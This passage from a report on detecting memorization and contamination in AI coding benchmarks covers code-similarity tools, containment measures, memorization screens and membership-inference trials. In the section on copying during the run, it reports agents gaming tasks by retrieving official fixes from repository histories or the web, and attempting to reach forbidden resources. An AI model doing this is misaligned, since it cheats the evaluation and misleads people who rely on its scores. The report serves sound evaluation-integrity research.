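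4. It selects some of the hashes as the file's fingerprints. To do this, it moves a window along the list, w hashes at a time, and keeps the smallest hash in each window.
5. It looks for fingerprints that occur in both files.

Suppose the hashes are 41, 12, 35, 27, 9, 30 and 18, and w is 3. The smallest hash is 12 in the first two windows and 9 in the other three, so Dolos keeps only 12 and 9. The same rule applies to every file, so two files that share a run of at least k + w − 1 tokens always share at least one fingerprint.

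The similarity score is

similarity = (A's fingerprints that occur in B + B's fingerprints that occur in A) / (all fingerprints of A and B)

If an agent's script has 120 fingerprints, a notebook has 180, and 90 from each also occur in the other, the similarity is (90 + 90)/(120 + 180), or 60%.

The similarity score can be low even when the agent copied everything it submitted. If a script with 100 fingerprints comes entirely from a notebook with 400, the score is 200/500, or 40%.

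Dolos also discards the values of numbers. It treats the tuned cut-offs in the invented APTOS notebook, `[0.537, 1.472, 2.618, 3.284]`, the same as `[0.5, 1.5, 2.5, 3.5]`. The tuned values were the best evidence in that notebook, so an auditor who uses Dolos should also search the agent's code for distinctive constants.

### Why human solutions are the right yardstick

MLE-bench uses Dolos to compare each agent's code with the top 50 notebooks from the same Kaggle competition. Chan and colleagues disqualify any attempt with a similarity score over 60% against one of these notebooks and flag it for further review. The check covers notebooks but not discussion posts or code on GitHub, where some APTOS competitors published their solutions.

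A provider's filter may block some recitation before it can be compared with the original. Chan and colleagues also tried to test Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the service repeatedly blocked its replies because a filter had flagged them as recitation.

Whether 60% is a high score depends on how similar independent solutions to the same competition are. All competitors load the same files and write their predictions in the same format, and many use the same libraries and pretrained networks. Two people who have never seen each other's work can therefore produce quite similar code. Comparing human solutions with each other shows how much overlap the task itself creates.

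A finding that an agent did not copy is most convincing if the agent's code resembles the human solutions less than they resemble one another.

To treat the agent and the humans alike, the auditor should compare the agent's highest similarity score against 50 human notebooks with each human notebook's highest score against the other 49. An average over pairs of human notebooks would be too low a baseline, because the agent's score is the largest of 50 results. Suppose the agent's highest score is 55%. If 20 of the 50 human notebooks score at least as high, the agent's score is ordinary. If none do, the p-value is 1/51, or about 2%, and the agent's code deserves a closer look even though its score is below MLE-bench's threshold.

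People also copy from each other, so the auditor should first remove forks and notebooks that credit another notebook as their source. Otherwise, the baseline will include copied code.

Agents may also write in a different style from people. If an agent puts everything in one long script with many error checks, its code could be less similar to the notebooks than the notebooks are to one another, even if it took its whole strategy from one of them. A useful second baseline is the same agent's code for competitions held after its model was trained. If the agent's code resembles human notebooks more closely on old competitions than on new ones, style can't explain the difference.

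### Containment in whole repositories

The clearest evidence that current models reproduce long stretches of public code comes from *E2E-SWE* (Ding, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents build complete programs. Each of its 186 tasks gives the agent a written specification derived from a real GitHub repository. The agent starts with an empty folder and no network access, and must write a project that passes hidden tests.

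The researchers then compared each project with the original repository. They split the code into tokens and took every run of 12 consecutive tokens within each file. If G is the collection of runs in the agent's code and R is the collection in the original, then

containment = |G ∩ R| / |G|

A repeated run can match only as many times as it occurs in the original. If the agent's code contains a run ten times and the original contains it three times, three of the ten count as matches. The score is the percentage of runs in the agent's code that match, so a short project copied entirely from a large repository scores 100%.

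The table gives results for the five models that exceeded 50% on any task and for GPT-5.6 Sol, the best of the others. The containment figures come from one run per task, and the success rates are averages over four runs.

| Model | Tasks solved | Highest containment | Tasks above 50% | Tasks above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 65.3% | 98.38% | 30 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 67.7% | 97.77% | 25 | 10 |
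| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.9% | 98.49% | 24 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 42.3% | 94.52% | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.1% | 91.87% | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.2% | 14.35% | 0 | 0 |

Eight of the 13 models had containment of 33.34% or less on every task. These models worked from the same specifications as the others, so their results are a good baseline for overlap that comes from the task. Containment of more than 90% is far above that baseline. Because the network was off and the folder held no original code, memorization is by far the most likely explanation for it.

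The security company Endor Labs also found signs of memorization in Claude Fable 5. In its own coding test, the company flagged 38 instances of apparent cheating and attributed 33 to memorization.

High containment was only weakly connected with success, and Ding and colleagues conclude that a large overlap with the original code is far from a guarantee of it. On tasks with containment above 50%, Claude Fable 5's success rate was 0.6 percentage points lower than on its other tasks, while the rates for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were 9.6 and 5.3 points higher.

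These differences are too uncertain to show that memorization didn't help. Each group above 50% has only 24 to 30 tasks, which gives each difference a margin of error of about 20 points. The memorized repositories may also have been harder to build, which would hide a benefit. A better test would use a model with low containment, such as GPT-5.6 Sol, to measure how hard those tasks are. If Claude Fable 5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol by much more on the 30 high-containment tasks than on the other 156, memorization would be a plausible explanation.

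The 30 tasks are 16% of the benchmark, and Claude Fable 5 solved about 65% of them, so memorized code in these tasks added at most about 10 points to its overall score. Without those points, it would still have solved about 55% of the benchmark. This limit leaves out any help from memorized code in projects with lower containment.

### Other ways to measure overlap

Two other benchmarks report much lower overlap, partly because they measure it differently. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents' successful patches (code changes) with reference patches, using Jaccard similarity on distinct added lines instead of words.

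On refactoring tasks, in which the agent reorganizes code without changing what it does, Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 0.51 and GPT-5.4 averaged 0.35. On tasks that required new tests, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 had averages between 0.08 and 0.11.

The researchers take the refactoring results to mean that agents share roughly a third to half of their added lines with the reference. The real share is probably higher, because Jaccard similarity divides the number of shared lines by the number of distinct lines across both patches. If two patches are the same length and have a similarity of J, each shares 2J/(1 + J) of its lines with the other, which is 68% for J = 0.51 and 52% for J = 0.35.

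Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that the agents wrote their solutions independently. But the average score would also be 0.51 if a fifth of the patches were exact copies and the rest averaged 0.39, so individual scores matter more than the average. Even independent patches can overlap heavily, because much of refactoring is moving existing code, and 64% of these tasks specify the new code's interface. Patches by several programmers who hadn't seen the reference would show how much overlap to expect without copying.

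*RECREATIONWORLD* (2026) describes a benchmark in which agents rebuild an application by using it, without seeing its source code. After removing comments and boilerplate, the researchers counted the lines that were identical in the agent's code and the original, then divided by the length of the original. Across four platforms, the median overlap was between 0.014% and 0.088%, and the maximum was 3.188%.

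Dividing by the original's length gives lower figures than containment would, because the agents' applications were usually much shorter than the originals, with a median of 16.9% as many lines. An application of that length could not score above 16.9% even if the agent had copied every line. If the application with the maximum overlap was of median length, about 19% of its lines matched the original. With the same correction, the median overlaps are about half a percent of the agent's code or less, so large-scale copying was probably rare. However, the researchers acknowledge that exact line matching would miss copied code whose names or structure had been changed.

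### How Anthropic screens submitted patches

Developers can use the same kind of comparison to check their own benchmark scores. Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, describes how the company screened three versions of SWE-bench for memorization.

A Claude model compared each patch with the official fix and estimated the probability, from 0 to 1, that the patch came from memory. It looked for signs such as distinctive comments, or identical code where other approaches were possible. It was instructed to discount overlap that any competent solver would produce. A simpler rule flagged patches that shared many comments with the fix. If either method flagged any model's attempt at a problem, Anthropic removed that problem for all the models and recalculated the scores.

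Anthropic repeated this with many probability thresholds. At 0.7, the screen removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark, and Claude Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. The original leads were 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on SWE-bench Pro and 9.5 on SWE-bench Multilingual. Anthropic concludes that memorization does not explain the improvement.

This is reasonable evidence about which model is better, particularly because the lead held at every threshold. It is weaker evidence of how much memorization raised either model's score. Anthropic calls its detectors imperfect and gives no error rate for them. Correct patches for the same bug often resemble each other, so the screen may remove problems that a model solved without memorization. The screen would probably miss patches that reuse a memorized idea in new code.

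Some evidence also suggests that Claude Mythos Preview benefited from memorization. As Anthropic relaxed the screen, returning flagged problems to the test, the older models' success rates fell, while Claude Mythos Preview's stayed about the same. Anthropic says this is consistent with the model having memorized some of the harder problems, which the older models could not solve.

Readers can easily misunderstand what a published score includes. According to the blog post *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores*, Anthropic's published score of 64.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 included flagged problems. The post quotes Anthropic's announcement, which says only that the model's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 holds without those problems. Raghavendra and colleagues, however, write that Anthropic left the flagged problems out of its headline scores.

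Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) reports a score of 81.2% on SWE-bench Pro, and its section on the benchmark doesn't mention a memorization screen. A screen would have been useful, since the previous version, Claude Fable 5, had more high-containment projects than any other model in E2E-SWE. The most informative report would give scores with and without the flagged problems and list those problems.

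### Same behaviour, different code

All these comparisons work poorly on Type IV clones. To find them, Meeus and colleagues ran the code. They gave open models the beginning of a function from the models' training data, including its name and inputs, along with up to 250 tokens of the context before it. The models wrote the rest, and a coding agent ran the original and the model's version on the same inputs.

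Most real functions won't run on their own because they depend on other files or outside services, so the agent built a small test environment for each function, with stand-ins for whatever was missing. It aimed for ten different inputs per function. A test counted only if at least eight inputs worked, they ran at least 80% of the function's lines, and the original function gave at least two different results. About 90% of the tests met these conditions. Two runs matched only if everything observable was the same, including returned values, errors and changes to files.

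A function counted as functionally memorized if it met three conditions:

- The model's version behaved like the original on at least 80% of the inputs.
- Its text was not close to the original, with a BLEU score below 0.75.
- A reference model's version did not reach 80%.

The reference model was an earlier checkpoint or a related model with less exposure to the function. The third condition excludes functions that a model can write from general skill. This matters because the OLMo 3 32B reference matched the behaviour of up to 6.3% of functions in one language.

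Between 0.3% and 3.4% of functions met all three conditions, depending on the model and the programming language. Another language model had selected these functions for their meaningful logic, such as hard-coded business rules, so the percentages don't apply to code in general. In one example, the original contained fixed values for particular cities. The audited model wrote a completely restructured version that gave the same results as the original on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none.

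Text comparison would have missed most of these cases. For OLMo 3 32B, 92.2% of the functions that the execution tests flagged were not close to the original in wording. Of the functions that text comparison flagged, 66.9% did not behave like the original. A single wrong number can change a function's results even when nearly all its text matches the original.

As with other comparisons between checkpoints, some of these cases may reflect better programming skill rather than memorization. Hard-coded values are the most convincing evidence of memorization, because programming skill would not reveal them.

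Running the code took two to five minutes per function, so the researchers also tried faster methods on one set of Python functions. The best was a language model that judged whether two functions do the same thing. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it found 68% of the functions that the execution tests had matched, compared with 26% to 29% for text comparison. Only 1.97% of the functions in this set were true matches, so among 10,000 of them the model would correctly flag about 134 and wrongly flag about 98. Its flags are therefore best used to choose which functions to run.

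None of these studies ran execution tests on complete Kaggle solutions, which would be poorly suited to them. Every APTOS entry turns photographs into grades, and two good entries will often agree even if neither copied the other. Testing individual steps would be more useful. The invented APTOS notebook has a function called `fade_rim` with an unusual setting, 0.83. An auditor could run this function and the agent's image-processing code on the same ten photographs. If the results were identical pixel for pixel, the agent's code would almost certainly contain the same operation and setting, whatever its names and structure. Code by agents whose models predate the notebook could serve as a baseline.

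### Memory or copying during the run

A match with the original is evidence of memorization only if the agent could not have read the original while it worked, and agents often can. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* (Jain) describes an audit of run logs by Cursor, which makes coding tools. The audit found that in 63% of the SWE-bench Pro bugs that Claude Opus 4.8 fixed at its maximum effort setting, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out. The fixes were in the repositories' histories or on the web. Someone who checked only the finished patches could have mistaken many of these for memorization.

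The log of a run usually lists the agent's commands, the output it received and the code it wrote. The auditor can search the log for the first appearance of each distinctive detail in the final code. For the four tuned cut-offs in the APTOS notebook, the log might show one of the following.

| First appearance of the cut-offs | Likely source |
|---|---|
| A web page or file that the agent opened | Copying during the run |
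| The output of the agent's own tuning code | Computation during the run |
| Code that the agent wrote, with no earlier source | Memorization |

The last row requires a complete log. An agent can download a file and run it without displaying its contents, or use a package that contains the solution. The auditor should also check network traffic, downloaded files and installed packages. The agent's own explanation is useful but may be incomplete, so if it doesn't mention the original, that is not evidence that the agent didn't use it.

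Automated checks can narrow the search. MLE-bench includes a tool that uses GPT-4o to check logs for attempts to reach forbidden resources, calls to other language models and predictions written by hand. Raghavendra and colleagues searched their agents' commands for attempts to look up solutions and found them in four of 210 trials. All four of those trials failed the task.

The detectors in *RECREATIONWORLD* count every command aimed at the network or at protected files, including blocked ones and repeats. A high count means that an agent kept trying, but the agent may have obtained nothing.

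The order of events can also show whether the agent needed the memorized code. In one SWE-bench problem, Claude Mythos Preview's final patch contained the same helper functions as the official fix. According to Anthropic, the model had already derived, built and tested its own solution, and seemed to recall the official one only at the end. The patch is good evidence of memorization, but the model might well have solved the problem without recalling the official fix.

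If the log doesn't show where the code came from, the auditor can rerun the task without network access or repository history. When Cursor did this, Claude Opus's scores fell sharply. Part of such a drop could come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation, so the code is more informative than the score. If the same distinctive constants or comments reappear when the agent has nothing to copy them from, they almost certainly come from the model's memory.

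## Testing a detector on documents known to be in the training data

An auditor usually cannot check a detector's result on a winning Kaggle post, because the developer keeps the training data secret. But the auditor can test the detector on a model whose training data is known. In the best trials, researchers add documents to the training data a known number of times, keep similar documents out, and count how often the detector is right. The added documents are called injected documents.

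Published error rates are a poor substitute for testing a detector on known training documents. OLMo-Detect showed that the same detector can do well on one kind of text and no better than chance on another.

### The steps of a trial

1. Choose several hundred documents like those in the audit, such as unpublished notebooks or recent papers. Search the training corpus and drop any document that it already contains.
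2. Assign each document at random to be left out or to appear a set number of times, such as 1, 4, 16 or 64.
3. Mix the copies into ordinary training data and train the model.
4. Give all the documents, in random order, to someone who runs the detector without knowing the assignments. Fix the threshold before revealing them.
5. Report the false-positive rate for the documents left out, and the share of members flagged at each number of copies.

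When documents are randomly added to the training data or held out, the two groups differ only by chance in date, style and vocabulary. A blind baseline, which sees the documents but not the model, should therefore do no better than guessing. Reporting results separately for each number of copies in the training data matters because a single average depends on how many heavily repeated documents the trial includes.

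*Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021), which introduced LiRA, argues that average accuracy is also a poor summary of a detector's performance. Suppose a trial has 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members. One detector flags 10 members and no non-members. Another flags 505 members and 495 non-members. Both are right 50.5% of the time, but only the first detector's flags are strong evidence of membership. The paper recommends reporting the true-positive rate at a false-positive rate of 0.1% or less.

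### How many non-members a trial needs

Showing that false alarms are rare takes many non-members. If a detector's true false-positive rate were 1%, the chance of no false alarms among 300 independent non-members would be

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

If a detector raises no false alarms on 300 non-members, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that its false-alarm rate is below about 1%. In general, when there are no false alarms among n non-members, the upper limit is about 3/n, so showing a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 non-members. One false alarm among 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%, and the auditor would need about 475 non-members in total, with no further false alarms, to bring it back to 1%.

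The rule applies to independent documents, so 300 passages from 30 papers give much less evidence than 300 papers. It also assumes the auditor tested only one detector. If ten detectors each had a true false-alarm rate of 1% and made independent errors, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one produced no false alarms on 300 papers. An auditor who picks the best of several detectors should test it again on new documents.

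### Hubble

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports the broadest public trial. It trained pairs of language models on the same English web text, but added book passages, biographies, test questions and other short texts to the training data of only one model in each pair. The main models have 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens.

The researchers randomly assigned each text to appear between 0 and 256 times. They first removed 7,540 documents that matched the injected texts, so that the copy counts would be accurate. The table gives AUCs for the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 500 billion tokens. The passages come from little-read books on Project Gutenberg.

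| Copies | Passages, average log-probability | Passages, Min-K%++ | MMLU questions, average log-probability | MMLU questions, Min-K%++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 256 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

Texts that appeared once in the training data were almost undetectable, but those that appeared 64 times were almost always detected. Pooling all the injected passages gives an AUC of 0.63 for average log-probability, which is too high for passages that appeared once and too low for those that appeared 64 times.

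Min-K%++ was the best method at low numbers of copies, but it got worse on the book passages as the number of copies rose from 64 to 256, which surprised Wei and colleagues. A likely reason is the flaw in its formula described earlier, which can make it score the most thoroughly memorized text too low. An auditor who tests with only a few copies of each document could miss this weakness.

On nearly all tasks, memorization also rose more slowly with the number of copies in the models trained on 500 billion tokens than in those trained on 100 billion. The larger models memorized texts after fewer copies. A commercial model is larger than Hubble, which tends to increase memorization, but it is also trained on far more text, which tends to reduce it. An auditor therefore can't take the detection rate for a commercial model directly from the table.

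The result also depends on the kind of probe. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens gave significantly higher probabilities than its partner to Wikipedia passages that appeared four times, but a test of exact reproduction showed no difference until passages appeared 16 times. The model memorized some details in the biographies, such as occupations and email addresses, differently from others. A trial that asks about a paper's results should therefore include several kinds of fact.

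Hubble's models and injected texts are public, so an auditor can run a new detector on them without training anything. This is a good first test because a detector that fails on texts injected 64 times is unlikely to be useful elsewhere.

### Copyright traps

In *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) applied to books the mapmakers' old practice of adding invented streets to catch copiers. They used a language model to write meaningless sequences of 25, 50 or 100 tokens, and inserted a different one into each of thousands of public-domain books. Each sequence appeared between 1 and 1,000 times in its book. The books then became part of the training data for another model, CroissantLLM, which has 1.3 billion parameters. It trained on 3 trillion tokens and went through the books twice.

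The next table gives AUCs for the reference ratio, which was the best detector for the longest and most repeated traps. Each figure comes from 500 traps in the training data and 500 similar sequences left out of it, so its standard error is about 0.02.

| Copies in the book | 25 tokens | 50 tokens | 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
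| 1,000 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

These AUCs are far lower than Hubble's. CroissantLLM trained on about 2,300 tokens per parameter, compared with about 60 for the largest Hubble model, so each copy was a smaller part of the training data and CroissantLLM had less capacity to memorize it. The placement of the copies may also have reduced their effect. An average-length book with 1,000 copies of a 100-token trap fills about 100 training sequences, so each sequence contains about ten copies. The model can use the first copy in a sequence to predict the rest, so training on them probably adds little memorization. Copies of a real notebook on different websites would not have this problem.

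Traps that were hard for another model to predict were easier to detect. For 100-token traps with 1,000 copies, the AUC rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable traps to about 0.8 for the least predictable. If the same is true of notebooks, unusual constants, which are hard to guess, are also good targets for a detector.

Meeus and colleagues also tested two published methods on whole books without traps, 500 from the training data and 500 left out of it at random. The method from *Did the Neurons Read your Book?* had an AUC of 0.513, down from 0.86 in its original test, and Min-K% had 0.524, down from 0.88. The researchers attribute the drop to CroissantLLM's weak memorization. But the original tests compared older books with newer ones, so part of the drop probably came from removing that difference in age.

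### How the trace fades with further training

A detector's success also depends on when the document appeared in training. In a set of smaller Hubble models, Wei and colleagues injected the texts during only one part of training. The model trained on them only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of training, while the one trained on them only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model trained on them throughout.

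In *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) measured the same effect on benchmark scores. They injected questions from seven benchmarks into the training data between 4 and 144 times each, held out 10,000 others, and compared the model's accuracy on the two groups. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained on the standard 20 tokens per parameter correctly answered 52% of the held-out questions, 68% of those injected four times and 95% of those injected 144 times.

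The advantage disappeared as training continued on new text. The researchers injected the questions early in the training of a 124-million-parameter model, and after about 100 more tokens per parameter, even the questions with 144 copies had no advantage. Some of the advantage remained when the model instead kept training on the same 100 million tokens, so forgetting seems to depend on new text.

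They found a similar pattern in OLMo-7B, a larger open model. Starting from a checkpoint partway through its training, they added four copies of four benchmarks to the training data, which raised accuracy by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training time, that gain had shrunk by 87%, to about two points.

*Train Once, Answer All* repeated the forgetting experiment and got the same results, except that the advantage for questions with 144 copies was still statistically significant after the same amount of further training. The researchers suspect that these questions were simply easier. Scoring every group with a model trained on none of the questions would show whether they were.

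These experiments measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions, and a detector that uses token probabilities might still find a trace of the documents after the gain in accuracy has disappeared. Even so, most detectors will seem more accurate than they are if the model sees every document near the end of training. It is better to spread the copies across training, or to inject different documents at different times and report the results for each time separately.

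It is usually unknown when in training a model saw a real document. A famous 2019 solution may appear on many web pages scattered through training, which helps a model retain it. Bordt and colleagues found the largest gains for questions whose copies were spread evenly through training rather than clustered towards the end. An obscure paper that appears once, near the beginning, is much less likely to leave a trace.

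### How closely the trials resemble a real audit

Most of these trials injected texts much shorter than a paper. The table compares these trials with the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, described earlier, which added whole documents to OLMo 2's mid-training data.

| Trial | Largest model | Injected text | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion parameters | About 100 tokens on average | 1 to 256 |
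| Meeus and colleagues | 1.3 billion | 25 to 100 tokens, inside a book | 1 to 1,000, each read twice |
| Bordt and colleagues | 7 billion | Test questions of about 50 tokens | 4 to 144 |
| Banaei and colleagues | 1 billion | Whole documents, including arXiv papers | Mostly 1, up to 8 |

A paper of 10,000 tokens gives a detector about 100 times as much text as a typical Hubble passage. The extra text helps less than one might expect, because Banaei and colleagues found almost no benefit from scoring more than the first few thousand tokens. Their trial is the closest match for a paper, although it used a small model that was trained on the documents late in its training.

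Repetition is harder to match. An ordinary paper may exist in a handful of copies, so Hubble's results for 1 and 4 copies are more relevant than those for 64. A popular Kaggle notebook may have many forks, but some use a different model and others keep only the image preprocessing. The language model's developer may also remove most of the forks as near-duplicates. A realistic trial for a repository would inject one original with a varied set of forks, then measure how often the detector flags the original and how often it flags unrelated code. None of the trials by Wei and colleagues, Meeus and colleagues or Bordt and colleagues included a repository.

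### Cheaper trials

Few auditors can pretrain a model, so they usually fine-tune an open model on half the documents and run the detector on all of them. Detection is then easier than in a real audit, because the model is trained on the documents last, often several times, with little other text mixed in. For example, Puerto and colleagues could detect collections of GitHub files after fine-tuning but not after ordinary pretraining.

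Failure in a fine-tuning trial is therefore more informative than success. A detector that misses documents a model was just trained on several times will almost certainly miss a single copy from pretraining. If the detector finds them, it still needs a harder test. The auditor can mix one copy of each document into a large amount of ordinary training text, continue training on other text, and run the detector at intervals to see how long the documents remain detectable.

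An auditor can also test a detector without training a model, because some developers of open models publish their checkpoints and the order of their training data. The auditor can pick documents that the model was trained on between two checkpoints and check whether the detector's scores for them rise from the earlier checkpoint to the later one. Meeus and colleagues found that the AUC for their longest traps rose steadily throughout training without levelling off.

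If the developer shuffled the training data, the documents before and after a given checkpoint differ only by chance. Those after the checkpoint can then serve as non-members from the same source and period, which are otherwise hard to find. The auditor should still check that none of them has a copy earlier in the data. This method works only for open models, and the detector may behave differently on a commercial one.

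### Why random choice gives a valid false-positive rate

A trial establishes error rates for one model and one group of documents. In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue that such rates can't be applied to a commercial model. The relevant false positive rate for a particular post is how often the detector would flag it if the developer had trained the same model without it. Nobody outside the company can retrain the model to measure that rate.

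Testing the detector on other unseen posts doesn't measure how often it would flag the winner's post if that post had been left out of training. Suppose the winner's post would still score high in half of all possible training runs that left it out, perhaps because it is easy to predict, while other unseen posts always scored low. The test would show no false positives, but the false-positive rate for the winner's post would be 50%.

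Zhang and colleagues describe a way round this for documents that are not yet public. Before publishing, the author draws a marker string at random from a large set X and adds it to the document. Once the model is out, the auditor ranks all the strings in X by the probability the model gives them, and flags the document if the published string is among the top k. If the model did not train on the document, then

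false-positive rate ≤ k / (number of strings in X)

With 1,000 possible strings and k = 10, the rate is at most 1%. However the model ranks the strings, only ten can be in its top ten, so a string drawn at random has at most a 1% chance of being one of them. We can calculate this bound without knowing what is in the training data.

The guarantee requires that publishing the string does not affect the rest of the training data. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J. K. Rowling chose her hero's name at random, with "Leo Osborne" as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that was not trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because the name is all over the web. The same problem would arise with a winning Kaggle method that later competitors discuss. A meaningless string avoids this because nobody has a reason to quote it, and it can also be hidden from readers. Meeus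 and colleagues hid a trap in a web page and confirmed that a standard crawler collected it.

A test with a low false-positive rate can still be unlikely to detect a marker. The results for copyright traps suggest that a short marker on a single page would usually leave no measurable trace. Organizers of a new competition could make detection more likely by putting the same long marker on every page and post. Developers might then remove it as repeated text. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) describes traps whose copies differ slightly. Markers cannot help with APTOS because its solutions have been public since 2019.

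For documents that are already public, Zhang and colleagues accept long verbatim extraction as evidence, since a model would almost never produce a long and unusual passage by chance. That standard suits a court case. An auditor who only wants to know how much to trust a benchmark score can reasonably act on weaker evidence, as long as the audit report doesn't present the detector's error rate in a test as its error rate on the commercial model.

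### Datasets in their original order

Some datasets list their items in an arbitrary order. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) uses this to test whether a model has seen a dataset file. If it hasn't, it should have no systematic tendency to assign the published order a higher probability than other orders. If it assigns the published order a higher probability than nearly all random ones, it has probably trained on the file.

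The simplest version computes the log-probability of the whole dataset in its original order and again after each of many random shuffles. The p-value comes from the formula given earlier for completion probes, with shuffles in place of comparison passages. With 99 shuffles the p-value cannot fall below 1/100, so very strong evidence would require a very large number of shuffles. Oren and colleagues therefore also divide the dataset into blocks of neighbouring items and shuffle the items within each block. For each block, they subtract the average log-probability of the shuffled versions from the log-probability of the original. They then use a t-test to check whether the average difference across blocks is above zero. This can give very small p-values with about 50 shuffles per block.

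"Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models" checked its detection method on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, with ten test sets of about 1,000 items each deliberately added to the training data. Each set appeared between 1 and 100 times. The method detected every set that appeared at least ten times and sometimes one that appeared only twice. The researchers also applied it to four public models and found little sign of widespread contamination.

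*MEGAVERSE* got a very different result with the same test. At a strict significance level of 0.001, it reports contamination in every open model it examined except Gemma's base model. The flagged datasets include XQUAD, a reading test with several questions about each passage. If the file keeps those questions together, any model will assign the original order a higher probability than a shuffled one, so the test can flag a model that has never seen the file, even at this significance level.

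An auditor can use the test on a Kaggle data file only if the rows are in no meaningful order. Rows sorted by date, ID or label would cause false alarms. The test also misses a dataset that the developer shuffled or split into separate items before training. It doesn't work for a paper or notebook, because the order of the paragraphs or cells is never arbitrary.

### Three detectors on 25 models

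Detectors for whole collections can do badly outside the conditions in which their designers tested them. In the largest recent check, *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026) tested three methods on 25 models, mostly instruction-tuned, whose training data was known or could be inferred from the developers' descriptions. Only 201 of 335 verdicts were correct.

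The three methods were CoDeC, LLM Dataset Inference (by Maini and colleagues), and Post-Hoc Dataset Inference. LLM Dataset Inference needs unseen documents, which Post-Hoc Dataset Inference replaces with synthetic ones from a language model.

The results look worse when compared with always predicting "not trained". The totals below are sums over the paper's separate experiments, with CoDeC's inconclusive scores counted as incorrect.

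| Method | Correct verdicts | Correct if the answer were always "not trained" |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Dataset Inference | 105 of 144 | 96 of 144 |
| Post-Hoc Dataset Inference | 25 of 47 | 28 of 47 |
| CoDeC | 71 of 144 | 96 of 144 |

LLM Dataset Inference found 23 of the 48 collections that models had trained on and raised 14 false alarms. All 14 came from the training sections of three datasets, and the method flagged those sections for every model that had not trained on them. Zarzecki and colleagues used each dataset's test section as the comparison documents that models had not seen, and they suggest that the training and test sections differed in difficulty or style. Testing more models would not have removed this error, because it came from the comparison documents.

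Some of the false alarms may also reflect wrong labels. One of the three datasets was MMLU, which the researchers counted as unseen by OLMo 2 because the developers had not deliberately trained on it. But much of OLMo 2's web text comes from DCLM-baseline, where Xu and colleagues found copies of more than a quarter of the MMLU test questions they searched for. A developer's description is not enough to show that a document was not in the training data, so a trial should include a search of the corpus.

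CoDeC did much better when Zawalski and colleagues compared very different collections than it did here, where it had to separate sections of the same collection. On Pythia models, it flagged every section, including those the developers had kept out of training. This supports the earlier evidence that it detects familiarity with a type of text.

Post-Hoc Dataset Inference failed because its synthetic documents were too easy to distinguish from real ones. With only 2,000 documents per collection to learn from, the generator produced text that a simple classifier could tell from real text with an AUC of about 0.8 to 0.9, without using the audited model. When Zarzecki and colleagues used a generator trained on nearly the full collections, that AUC fell to about 0.5 to 0.6, and correct verdicts on the Pythia models rose from 12 to 23 out of 32. An audit of MLE-bench would have far fewer documents,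 since five popular posts for each of its 75 competitions make only 375.
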